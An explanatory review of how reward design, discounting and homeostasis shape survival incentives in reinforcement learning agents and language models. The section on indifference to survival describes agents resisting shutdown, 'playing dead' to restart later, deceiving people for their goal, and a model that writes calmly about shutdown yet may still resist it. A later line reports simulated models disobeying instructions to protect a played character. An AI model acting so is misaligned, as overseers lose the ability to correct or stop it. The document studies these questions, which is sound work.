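These cases do not clearly separate a lack of pain from a lack of knowledge, because a toddler who bites its tongue does not know that it is doing damage. The surgeon Paul Brand came closer with adults whose leprosy had destroyed the nerves in their hands and feet. He and his colleagues built gloves with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light when the wearer was risking injury. The wearers understood the warning but often carried on. An electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel worked better, but people switched it off when they wanted to finish a task. Brand's account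 is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that people often carry on despite knowing about harm when nothing makes them want to avoid it.

Some people manage without pain. In 2019 researchers described a Scottish woman in her seventies who had felt almost none all her life and often noticed burns only when she smelled them. Dramatic cases are more likely to get into medical journals, so we don't know how much insensitivity to pain shortens life on average.

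Pain can protect even an agent that cares little about the future, because it brings part of the penalty for later damage into the present. The agent with γ = 0.9 described earlier accepted death after 30 steps for a bonus of 0.05 per step, and its minimum was 0.044. If the fatal activity also caused a pain of 0.01 at each step, the net bonus would fall to 0.04, and the agent would refuse without having to become more patient or understand that it was going to die.

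The writer Gwern Branwen argues that pain has to be hard to ignore. Natural selection depends on survival and reproduction, but an animal can't learn much from its own death. It has to learn from more immediate signals, and may come to want things that harm it. Pain acts as a fixed check on these learned wants. If the animal could turn pain off whenever it thought it had a good reason, it would lose this check when its reason was mistaken, as did the people who switched off Brand's device.

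People can override the check, as they do when they run marathons or undergo surgery. It also covers only damage that pain nerves detect. Carbon monoxide can kill painlessly, and a cigarette causes little pain but contributes to disease decades later, so a smoker has to rely on foresight.

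## Does a pleasure maximiser outlive a pain minimiser?

If death has a value of zero and dying carries no penalty, a pleasure maximiser has a reason to stay alive, while a pain minimiser has a reason to die. Both reasons get stronger the further ahead the agent looks. A pain minimiser may still live a long time if dying hurts enough, or if it never learns that death would end its pain.

### Death as the end of percepts

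In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied how AIXI would treat its own death. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and no real computer can run it exactly. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

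At each step the agent acts and receives a percept, consisting of an observation and a reward. Martin and colleagues define death as the point at which percepts stop. The agent needs a new percept to choose its next action, so it can't act after death. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If they add up to 0.97, the missing 0.03 is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step.

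Martin and colleagues prove that an agent makes the same choices under this definition as it would with the usual death state that has a reward of zero, since missing rewards and zero rewards both add nothing to the total. An agent with no concept of death therefore behaves as though death were worth zero, even if its designer never chose that value.

They then consider an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and can take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids this action as long as it has an alternative worth more than zero. If rewards are always negative, it takes the fatal action. Both results follow from comparing the value of living with zero.

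A pleasure maximiser may still accept the fatal prize described earlier, because the prize arrives before death. The result for pain minimisers holds only if every reward is below zero. An agent that could avoid all pain forever would value its life at zero and have no preference between living and dying. But a 1% chance per step of a pain of 1 lowers the value of its life to −0.1 at γ = 0.9, which makes death the better choice.

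### Shifting every reward

Changing every reward by the same amount can reverse an agent's choice between life and death if the value of death stays at zero. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.2 per step, so its life is worth 2 at γ = 0.9. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, its life is worth −8 and it prefers to die.

The choice does not change if the designer lowers the reward for death as well. The agent then expects −1 per step for being dead, or −10 in total, so life is still better than death by 2, as it was at the start.

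| At γ = 0.9 | Value of living | Value of dying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2 | 0 | Live |
| Subtract 1 from every reward except death's | −8 | 0 | Die |
| Subtract 1 from every reward, including death's | −8 | −10 | Live |

Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards determines how strongly such an agent preserves itself. In the example, the agent changes its choice once the designer subtracts more than 0.2 from the rewards, whatever its discount factor.

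### How foresight affects each agent

The discount factor γ matters when dying brings its own pleasure or pain. A higher γ makes a pleasure maximiser refuse larger rewards for dying, but it makes a pain minimiser accept more painful deaths. A pain minimiser that receives −0.8 per step stays alive only if the pain of dying exceeds 8 at γ = 0.9, or 80 at γ = 0.99.

This could surprise a designer who raises γ without changing anything else. A penalty of 20 for dying keeps the pain minimiser alive at γ = 0.9, but once γ rises above 0.96, the agent chooses to die and take the penalty.

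For an agent that feels both pleasure and pain, the effect of foresight depends on which rewards come later. Suppose an agent will receive −1 per step for ten steps, then 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9 its life is worth −3, so it prefers death. At γ = 0.99 its life is worth 81, so it endures the bad period. If the pleasure came first and the pain lasted forever, and the agent could die only at the start, the far-sighted agent would choose death and the short-sighted one would choose life.

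Minimising pain does not make an agent careful about the future. At γ = 0.9, a pain of 10 thirty steps away weighs only 0.42, so the agent accepts it to avoid a pain of 1 now. A robot with this discount factor would skip a slightly painful repair and suffer serious damage later. At γ = 0.99, the later pain weighs 7.4, so the robot would choose the repair.

The same short-sightedness can keep a pain minimiser alive, because the pain of dying comes all at once and the pain of living is spread over time. If dying gives a reward of −5 and each step of living gives −0.8, an agent with γ = 0.8 values its life at −4 and stays alive. With γ = 0.9 it values its life at −8 and chooses to die.

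### What an agent learns by surviving

Like the animal in Sozou's account, AIXI lowers its estimate of the risk of death as it survives. Martin and colleagues prove that this happens even if the environment stays dangerous. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in a world with a 5% risk of death per step or in an otherwise identical world with no risk. Only its own death would be evidence of the danger, and it can't learn from that. As it survives, the probability it gives the dangerous world falls to 26% after 20 steps and 0.6% after 100. If it is in that world, its next step still carries a 5% risk.

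This reasoning is sound, even though it misleads some agents. If 1,000 agents start in each world, all 1,000 in the safe world and about 6 in the dangerous one survive 100 steps, so a survivor that believes it is safe is almost always right. The few survivors in the dangerous world have no way to find out that they are in it. As a pleasure maximiser becomes more confident that it is safe, it values the rest of its life more, so a fatal prize has to be larger to tempt it. It also has less reason to take precautions.

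AIXI can keep surviving and still believe that something could kill it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can either stay safe or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it gets no evidence about jumping and still believes that the fall might kill it. To become sure that it is immortal, it would have to take deadly risks and survive them.

### Drugs, heaven and hell

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier imagined a robot with AIXI as its brain. Its reward would depend partly on its battery level and the condition of its body, and partly on its teachers. Hutter thought the robot probably would not take drugs, meaning tamper with its own reward system, because it would then die and receive little reward in the long term.

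The version of AIXI in that article adds up its rewards without discounting until a fixed final step, so it accepts a fatal prize only if the prize exceeds everything it could still earn. If it earns 1 per step, it refuses a prize of 20 for most of its life but accepts one during its last 19 steps. Hutter's answer therefore depends on how strong the drug is and how much of the robot's life remains.

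Hutter thought that whether the robot would kill itself depended on its upbringing. It probably would if its teachers had led it to expect heaven, meaning the highest possible reward forever, and probably wouldn't if they had led it to expect hell. In his later work with Martin and Everitt, the designer's choice of reward range, instead of teaching, determines whether death is heaven or hell for the agent, perhaps without the designer noticing. Death is worth zero, which is the lowest possible reward if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the highest if they run from −1 to 0.

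Hutter left open whether an agent can learn self-preservation or needs some of it from the start. Since an agent can't learn from its own death, any aversion to dying has to come from a teacher, a designer or evolution.

### Step penalties and learned fear

Engineers often give an agent a small penalty at every step so that it finishes its task quickly. If dying also ends the episode and carries no extra penalty, the agent may learn to die instead of finishing the task. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues produced this behaviour by accident in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025). Their simulated agent had to walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the street ended the episode without penalty, and episodes lasted at most 150 steps.

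Sanchez and colleagues trained a neural network on 38 examples of approaching danger and 38 of safe movement. They penalised the agent when what it saw resembled the dangerous examples. One version assessed a single image at a time. Another assessed sequences of three images and had an adjustable threshold for how close the resemblance had to be to trigger the penalty.

| Version | Average episode length | Average fear penalty per episode |
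|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 steps | 0 |
| Single images | 61 steps | 29.6 |
| Sequences, low threshold | 129 steps | 6.2 |
| Sequences, middle threshold | 135 steps | 3.6 |
| Sequences, high threshold | 108 steps | 9.5 |

The single-image version penalised agents at every step, by about 0.5 on average. Living longer therefore meant a larger total penalty, and the agents learned to end their episodes early. The sequence version penalised behaviour that led toward the danger, so agents with a low or middle threshold lived longer than those with no fear.

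But the surviving agents hardly ever reached the goal. Their average reward for the task was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for earlier methods that began with a known good policy. An agent can survive for 150 steps by staying in a corner, so episode length alone is weak evidence that fear made it useful.

Some learners go further and attach pain mainly to death. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes an agent with a separate network that predicts the chance of a catastrophe within a set number of moves. Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, left out every other reward. Their agent gives a fatal state a danger of 1, the state before it a danger of γ, the one before that γ², and so on. It then picks the action whose predicted result is least dangerous. It learned to balance a pole on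 a moving cart in fewer steps than several standard algorithms. The approach suits this task because keeping the pole up is all the agent has to do.

A pain minimiser protects itself if its pain comes from dying rather than from living. Discounting can strengthen its incentive to delay death. Suppose its only pain is a pain of 1 at death, and it must die eventually. Delaying death by ten steps reduces the weight of that pain from 1 to 0.35 at γ = 0.9, but only to 0.90 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the weight would stay at 1, and the agent would have no reason to delay death.

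A penalty for death also has to be large enough. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this in a driving system that learns to keep its average fear below a set level. Because the fear signal has a known maximum, the designers can choose values that make a path leading to a safety violation always score lower than a safe one.

### Separate learners for reward and punishment

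Most agents combine pleasure and pain into one number. The MaxPain algorithm instead uses one learner for rewards and another for punishments. The reward learner assumes that the agent will take the most rewarding actions from then on, while the punishment learner assumes that it will take the most painful ones.

Suppose a robot next to a wall can either bump into it or turn away. An ordinary learner calculates the value of that spot as if the robot will turn away, so the spot looks harmless. MaxPain's punishment learner gives it a low value because it assumes a collision. At γ = 0.9, a spot one step further back gets nine tenths of that penalty. The low values spread outward to form a safety zone around the wall. The robot then combines the two learners' outputs, using a weight that sets how much each one counts.

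In earlier versions, the two learners worked largely independently. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) let each influence the other during training. The reward learner incurs a penalty for departing from what the pain-avoiding policy would do, and the punishment learner starts from what the reward-seeking policy would do. Early in training, when both are still unreliable, each has to rely less on the other. Without this adjustment, agents in a simple maze became overconfident, took shortcuts and learned too little about where collisions happened.

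Wang and Uchibe tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, with 5 points for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for each collision. An ordinary learner took the longest paths and collided most often. An earlier descendant of MaxPain quickly learned to avoid collisions, but its collision rate varied more in the hardest maze. The new method learned slightly more slowly at first, but then had more consistent collision rates and paths of competitive length. The comparison may favour the new method somewhat, because Wang and Uchibe tuned its settings for this study but took the other methods' settings from earlier work. They also tested whether the robot avoids damage, not whether it survives.

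Separating the learners does not help on every task. In *A Story of Two Streams*, Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2020) report that MaxPain did poorly at the video game Pac-Man. Their own method, Split Q-learning, also keeps rewards and punishments apart, but its punishment learner assumes the least painful future. Its settings control how strongly the agent reacts to each kind of outcome and how quickly it forgets what it has learned. A version named after addiction remembers rewards fully and partly forgets punishments, and one named after chronic pain does the opposite. Split Q-learning outperformed standard methods on several tasks, including a version of Pac-Man with rewards that changed over time.

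Wang and Uchibe's equations also allow separate learners to have different discount factors (γ). Suppose an agent receives 0.5 of pleasure and 0.6 of pain at every step. If γ is the same for both, its life is worth less than zero, so it prefers death if death is worth zero. If γ is 0.99 for pleasure and 0.9 for pain, its life is worth 50 − 6 = 44. If the two are swapped, its life is worth 5 − 60 = −55. An engineer could therefore reverse this agent's preference between living and dying without changing its rewards.

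### Reward functions that evolve

*On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) warns that rewards chosen by hand do not guarantee survival, and proposes maximising the probability of surviving many steps instead. Researchers can also evolve the rewards. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated a population of agents that gained energy by eating and lost it by moving. Agents were more likely to die when they had little energy and more likely to reproduce when they had plenty. Each child inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes, but learned its behaviour from scratch.

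The reward function had two parts, one for eating and one for moving, and both started close to zero. After 300 to 400 generations, eating had become clearly rewarding in all five runs. Movement uses energy, so Kanagawa and Doya expected it to become unpleasant. It did so slightly in three runs, but became strongly pleasant in the other two. They suspect that enjoying movement helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, although it wastes energy later in life. Where food was very easy to find, hardly any preferences evolved.

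The same researchers later added predators in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025). The agents could inherit a reward or a punishment for seeing a predator or another member of their own species. Fear of predators often evolved, and was stronger when predators could catch prey more easily. In two of the five standard runs, however, most prey evolved to like the sight of predators. These prey also strongly liked each other's company, and staying in groups may have protected them enough without fear.

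One run produced both kinds of prey. One lineage gathered in groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The fearful lineage eventually became the larger of the two. In a separate experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits that took 10 units of energy from an agent, the amount in ten pieces of food. Fear of the pits did not evolve, which suggests that moving predators are important for the evolution of fear.

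These simulations favour agents with at least some pleasures, but they do not test whether pain minimisers seek death. An agent that dies disappears and its children inherit nothing it has learned, so no agent ever learns that death would end its pain. A lineage with only negative rewards could survive if those rewards steered it toward food and away from predators. The rewards also do not depend on how hungry the agent is, as they would in an agent that regulates its body.

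Other work tries to tie rewards more directly to survival. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a reward function that agents can maximise only by maximising their evolutionary fitness. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, agents change their reward functions as they learn. Without outside intervention, the population gave up a behaviour that harmed it but had at first been rewarding.

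### Indifference to survival as a safety feature

An artificial agent that wants to stay alive may resist attempts to switch it off. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could prevent this by making the agent prefer death. Such an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of making itself more and more intelligent. Other safety devices of this kind depend on a rule about what the agent must not do, which a very intelligent agent might get around, whereas this agent would have no wish to avoid its own destruction.

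Martin and colleagues also warn that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a major design challenge. By the earlier arithmetic, a pain minimiser whose life is worth −80 accepts any death that reduces its reward by less than 80, and harming other people doesn't reduce its reward unless the designer has included that harm. If people block the safe method, it has a reason to use a dangerous one. It might also become able to do serious damage before it can destroy itself.

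In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) call such an agent "fairly safe" but "not very useful", because it shuts down instead of working. They study a wider range of agents that eventually shut down, and ask whether they still do so after a small change in the environment. They prove, for example, that if every nearly optimal policy shuts down within 100 steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, policies that are even closer to optimal will do so within 101. The guarantee fails if the change creates a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that the agent can leave, because the agent may "play dead" there and start again later.

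An agent that did not care whether it survived might avoid both problems, since it would neither resist shutdown nor seek it. This is hard to arrange with ordinary rewards, because the agent must value death exactly as much as living on. An agent that receives 0.2 per step values its life at 2 when γ = 0.9, so a reward of 2 at death would make it indifferent. But it will avoid death if its prospects improve and seek death if they get worse. At γ = 0.99 it values its life at 20, so a reward of 2 is far too small to make it indifferent.

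Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, defines indifference by how an agent compares two situations that differ only in whether it is running. An indifferent agent prefers one only by as much as it serves the agent's goal better, and places no extra value on its own existence. If its goal is to complete tasks, and a replacement would complete just as many, it doesn't mind being replaced. If the replacement would complete half as many, it still has a reason to keep running. Mao accepts this consequence and acknowledges that such an agent could also deceive people to achieve its goal. The proposal therefore adds a constraint that would stop the agent from treating its own existence as a means to anything.

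The evidence for this proposal so far concerns language. Mao scored 600 texts written by six versions of AI models for signs of an accepting attitude toward their own end. Training a model on 500 artificial examples shifted all five measures in the expected direction. Mao did not test whether the trained model was less likely to resist shutdown, but does discuss at length that a model can learn to write calmly about being switched off and still resist when someone tries it.

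## Does aiming for balance protect survival better than maximising?

An agent that aims for balance gets no reward for having more than it needs, so a huge prize cannot tempt it the way it tempts a maximiser. It can still die if it discounts steeply or misjudges what its body needs, and under the usual definition of its reward it may even prefer a painless death. Two small language models could usually hold one quantity at a target, but when they had two quantities to hold, they often let one of them run out of control.

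### Reward as a fall in drive

Bodies keep quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process known as homeostasis. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce the drive that arises when one of these quantities is off. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined his idea with reinforcement learning. The set point is the ideal internal state, and the drive D is the distance between the set point and the actual internal state H. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

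rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

An action that raises the drive brings a negative reward. To measure the drive, Keramati and Gutkin raise the deviation of each quantity to the power n, add the results and take the m-th root. If n and m are both 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance. They mostly use an n larger than m and an m larger than 1, because the rewards then behave more like those of real animals.

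For example, if n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the deviation. An animal that is 10 units short of food has a drive of 100. A meal of 2 units lowers the drive to 64, for a reward of 36. The same meal gives a reward of only 12 if the animal is 4 units short. A meal of 22 units would leave the hungrier animal 12 units over its set point, with a drive of 144 and a reward of −44.

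Needs also compete, so a large shortage of one thing can reduce the reward for getting another. An animal that is 4 units short of food and not thirsty gets a reward of 16 for making up the shortage. If it is also 10 units short of water, the reward for the same meal falls to about 1.3. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which rats worked harder for food when they were hungrier, and others in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour.

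### Why seeking reward keeps the agent near its set point

Suppose the drive starts at D₀ and then takes the values D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice. D₁ counts against the agent in the first reward and in its favour in the second, where it has an extra factor of γ, so together the two terms give −(1−γ)D₁. In the same way, D₂ contributes −(1−γ)γD₂. Collecting all the terms gives

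G = D₀ − (1−γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because the agent cannot change its starting drive, if γ is below 1, the plan with the most reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, and it also holds for an endless life if the drive stays bounded. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) proves a version for continuous time, with −ln γ in place of 1−γ.

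Consider an agent that can go straight to its set point or move further away first:

| Drives | Rewards | Total at γ = 1 | Total at γ = 0.999 | Total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, 20, 20, 0 | −10, 0, 20 | 10 | 9.96 | 6.2 |

Without discounting, the two paths are equally good. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk over hills, in which height stands for drive. Climbs and descents cancel out, so only the heights of the start and finish matter. A walker who discounts hurries downhill and stays at the bottom as long as possible.

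They conclude that an agent must discount to keep its body stable. An agent with γ = 1 could drift into a life-threatening state without penalty, as long as it planned to return. If it lived forever, it could keep putting off its return, much as Hutter's immortal agent keeps putting off its prize. This would give animals a reason to discount that is separate from hazards and population growth.

Hyperbolic discounting also favours the direct path, as Keramati and Gutkin note, but the weights change. With k = 1, successive rewards have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The weights on the later drives are the differences between these, which are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. The agent therefore discounts deviations from its set point more steeply than it discounts rewards.

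### Is discounting really necessary?

The argument depends on rewarding the change in drive. If the agent instead loses an amount equal to its drive at every step, it loses nothing after the start on the direct path in the table and 40 on the detour. An agent that weights all times equally then goes straight to its set point.

Splitting the original reward in two explains the difference. If D is the present drive and D′ the next one, then

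D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1−γ)D′

The discounted sum of the first part always equals the starting drive because the other terms cancel, so it cannot affect which plan is best. Engineers add terms like this to help an agent learn faster, a technique called reward shaping. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) mention this connection in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, though they too state that the optimality result requires discounting. The second part penalises the drive itself and shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. An undiscounted agent is indifferent to detours because this definition of reward does not penalise it for being out of balance along the way.

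Keramati and Gutkin's simulations also suggest that a learner can stay stable without discounting. Their agent could raise or lower a single internal quantity by one unit at a time. One agent that started 30 units from its set point never went more than 40 units away in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents run for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. Agents that started at the set point also stayed within bounds both with no discounting (γ = 1) and when only immediate reward counted (γ = 0).

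Learning keeps these agents near their set point. At first they move at random, so the chance of ten moves in a row in a given direction is about 1 in 1,000. Once an agent has stepped away from its set point and lost reward, it is less likely to take that step again. The agents therefore learned to avoid extreme states without ever visiting them, which matters because a real animal cannot learn from a fatal fever. But the test was easy, since only the agent's own actions changed its internal state.

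Discounting too steeply is also dangerous. Suppose a hungry agent has a drive of 10 that stays at 10 if it does nothing. A trip to find food would raise the drive to 12 for two steps, then lower it to zero permanently. The agent makes the trip only if 12(1−γ²) is less than 10, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.41. An agent with γ = 0.4 stays hungry forever, even though it is minimising its discounted deviation as the proof says.

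### What death is worth to a balanced agent

An agent that loses reward in proportion to its drive never gets a positive reward. It is a pain minimiser, so it prefers death if death is worth zero.

Rewarding the change in drive does not fully solve this problem. If rewards stop at death, the agent's total is the same as if its drive had stayed forever at the level it had when it died. An agent that dies at its set point is therefore scored as if it stayed perfectly balanced. If an agent at its set point expects a drive of 1 at every later step of its life, it values living at −1 and a painless death at zero.

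A hungry agent has more reason to live. If its drive is 10 now and 1 at every later step, staying alive is worth 9 to it. But a meal that satisfied its hunger and then killed it painlessly would be worth 10, so the agent would eat the meal.

This agent does have an advantage over a maximiser. Its drive cannot fall below zero, so its total reward can never exceed its present drive of 10. A designer can therefore set a penalty for death that no prize can outweigh. If death counts as a permanent drive of 100, the fatal meal is worth −80 at γ = 0.9 and the agent refuses it.

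Discounting still shrinks the penalty for death as death gets further away. Suppose the agent could stay exactly at its set point for a while and then die. At γ = 0.9, it rejects this plan if death comes after 30 steps, because the discounted penalty is about 4.2 and the plan is worth only 5.8. It accepts the plan if death comes after 60 steps, because the penalty has shrunk to 0.18 and the plan is worth about 9.8.

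### Warming up before the cold

Alcohol lowers body temperature. In a 1980 experiment described by Keramati and Gutkin, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive signal. Their temperature fell clearly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

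Hull's theory could not explain this response, because the animal begins to warm up while its temperature is still normal, which increases its drive. An agent that looks ahead can benefit from warming up early. Suppose alcohol will cool it by 2 degrees at the next step. If it warms up by 1 degree now, it will be 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold. The discounted sum of squared deviations is then 1 + γ, compared with 4γ if it does nothing, so warming up is better whenever γ is above 1/3. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the response over repeated trials, and their average temperature changed much as the animals' did.

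The theory also predicts that animals can learn to act deliberately before a need arises, such as by pressing a lever for heat when a signal warns of cold. A rival theory, in which the body adjusts by reflex to an expected need, does not predict this. Testing this prediction would be a stronger test of the theory than reproducing a known result.

### Judging food by its taste

Food and water take time to reach the blood, so an animal cannot wait to see how much its drive falls. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the animal estimates the benefit from taste and smell. This fits a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach, even though water satisfied their thirst equally well by either route.

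Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions but drink them eagerly when they are short of sodium. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, modelled this appetite with a single internal quantity, the sodium level. They fitted the model to the choices of sodium-deprived rats, which drank only a tenth of their intake as potassium chloride when sodium chloride was also available. The same model then reproduced the rats' dopamine responses to the taste of sodium, which were stronger when the rats were deprived than when they had had enough. This is fairly good evidence for the theory, because the model had not been fitted to the dopamine data.

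The simulated rats also drank lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride, as real rats do. This result is less impressive because Duriez and colleagues had assumed that the two salts taste the same to an inexperienced rat. But it still shows a weakness of aiming for balance. Lithium does not make up for missing sodium, so an animal that judges by taste can pursue what it mistakes for balance while still lacking sodium.

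Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating in a similar way. They add a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the animal's drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

If the drive is the squared deviation, a bonus of T has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nutrition in a bite. With a bonus of 4, the animal eats until it is 2 units above its real set point if each bite has one unit of nutrition, and 1 unit above if each bite has two. In simulations that started from hunger, agents with ordinary food settled at the set point, while agents with tasty food went past it and stayed above it.

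Keramati and Gutkin added the bonus to make the agent overeat, so it describes overeating more than it explains it. But it does show that a small addition is enough to separate reward from balance, because the proof holds only while all reward comes from a fall in the real drive. The rats that gave up food for brain stimulation may have had a very large bonus of this kind.

### Simulated bodies that need feeding

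Laurencon and colleagues criticised the original model because its internal state stays fixed between actions, so an agent that reaches its set point once can then do nothing. They built an agent whose body uses up its resources and gets tired, and put it in a space where each resource had a fixed location. The agent started with no knowledge of its body or surroundings and learned to minimise its discounted drive directly. After training, its estimates of future drive were lowest near whichever resource it lacked. Laurencon and colleagues present these estimates as maps, which are less convincing evidence than survival times would be.

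In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) gave their agent the harder task of controlling the eight joints of a simulated four-legged body to collect red and blue food. Each of its two nutrients started near zero, and the agent died if either rose above 1 or fell below −1, so it could die from overeating as well as starvation. In the basic version, a nutrient at zero would fall to −1 in about five and a half minutes of simulated time without food, and one piece of food made up for about 33 seconds of that decline. The reward was 100 times the fall in the nutrients' squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort.

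The agents learned to forage, and their diets over long periods resembled those of real animals. When the only food available contains too much of one nutrient and too little of another, species compromise differently. Some, for example, stop eating when they are as close as possible to their ideal diet, while others regulate one nutrient and ignore the other. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced three such patterns by changing how the simulated body processed nutrients. They kept the reward function the same, so a set point alone does not determine what an agent will eat.

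In this simulation, an agent can die only by moving far from its set point, and it loses reward on the way. This avoids the problem of a painless death, but many real dangers, such as cliffs, give no such warning because approaching them doesn't move an animal away from its set point.

Aiming for balance also protects only what the drive includes. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), one agent controls the food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot reach any. Each agent's energy has a 10% chance of dropping from high to low at every step, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. When the first agent's drive covered only its own energy, it rarely shared the food, even if it could see that its partner was starving. When its drive also included half of its partner's drive, it shared and the runs lasted much longer.

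The first result is surprising because the partner's starvation also ended the run for the agent with the food. But an agent rewarded for changes in drive loses nothing if the run ends while its own energy is high, as in the case of painless death.

### Can language models hold a target?

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models would keep a quantity near a target or try to maximise it. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, and gave each model ten trials of 100 steps on every task. In the simplest task, the model read the level of a quantity in an imaginary body and replied with the number of potatoes to eat. Eating raised the level, and random changes moved it up or down by a few units. After each step, the model received a reward, which fell if the level went too far in either direction.

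Both models largely succeeded with one target, but with two they often overconsumed one resource and sometimes stopped correcting the other. The quantities were independent and the resources unlimited, so the models did not need to choose between them. Many failures came after a period of success and long before the conversation reached the model's length limit, and the models seldom recovered.

In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini was about 300 units above one target when it started taking 15 units, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was taking 325 at once, and it finished 10,978 units above the target. The other quantity was 3 units off its target. In another run, the model held both targets until about step 42 and finished 227 units above one of them. In a third, an excess had fallen from 48 units to 31 when the model began taking 5 more units at almost every step.

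Another task had no upper target, but each additional unit of a resource earned less reward than the one before. The models could collect up to 10 units per step, and the best strategy was to divide them between two resources. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku collected only the first resource from step 11 and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Telling the models to balance the two helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still finished one of these runs with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other.

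Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising because reinforcement learning usually rewards it. They also suggest that a model may copy its own recent answers, whatever the situation. The second explanation fits several runs well. A model that writes 15, 20, 25 and eventually 325 may be continuing a number series, and one that keeps answering 5 may be repeating itself. Neither model need be trying to maximise anything. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but removing the reward messages, which they raise as an open question, would help.

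The published examples also do not show how often the models failed. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the pattern, because failures start at different times and affect different targets. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but a count of failed runs would still be useful.

Larger models may do better. In a simulated fishery, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that groups of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 agents kept the fish stock alive for all 12 months, while groups of GPT-4o mini agents typically took more than 70% of the fish in their first harvest and soon had none left. Sharing a fishery differs from holding two quantities steady, but the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini is a reason not to assume that newer, more capable models would fail as the two in *BioBlue*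 did.

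## How do language models weigh the future?

A language model has no fixed discount rate. On a standard questionnaire, several models look far more patient than people, but their answers can change with the wording of the question, the order of the options and whether the model reasons before answering. In simulations, some models protect the character they are playing even when this means disobeying an instruction. In a 2024 test, most models gave up points more readily to avoid a described pain than to gain a described pleasure.

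### Why there is no γ to look up

An engineer who builds a reinforcement learning agent chooses its discount factor γ. A language model first learns to predict text written by both patient and impatient people, so it can produce either kind of answer. Developers then train it to give answers that earn a high reward. Any discount factor in that training applies to the steps of the model's own work, such as the words of an answer, and doesn't determine how the model compares $100 today with $150 next year. The role and goal given in the prompt can also change its answer.

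The model also never gets the money or waits for it. When it picks the later payment, it may be expressing something like a preference, giving advice or predicting what a person would say, and the answer looks the same in each case.

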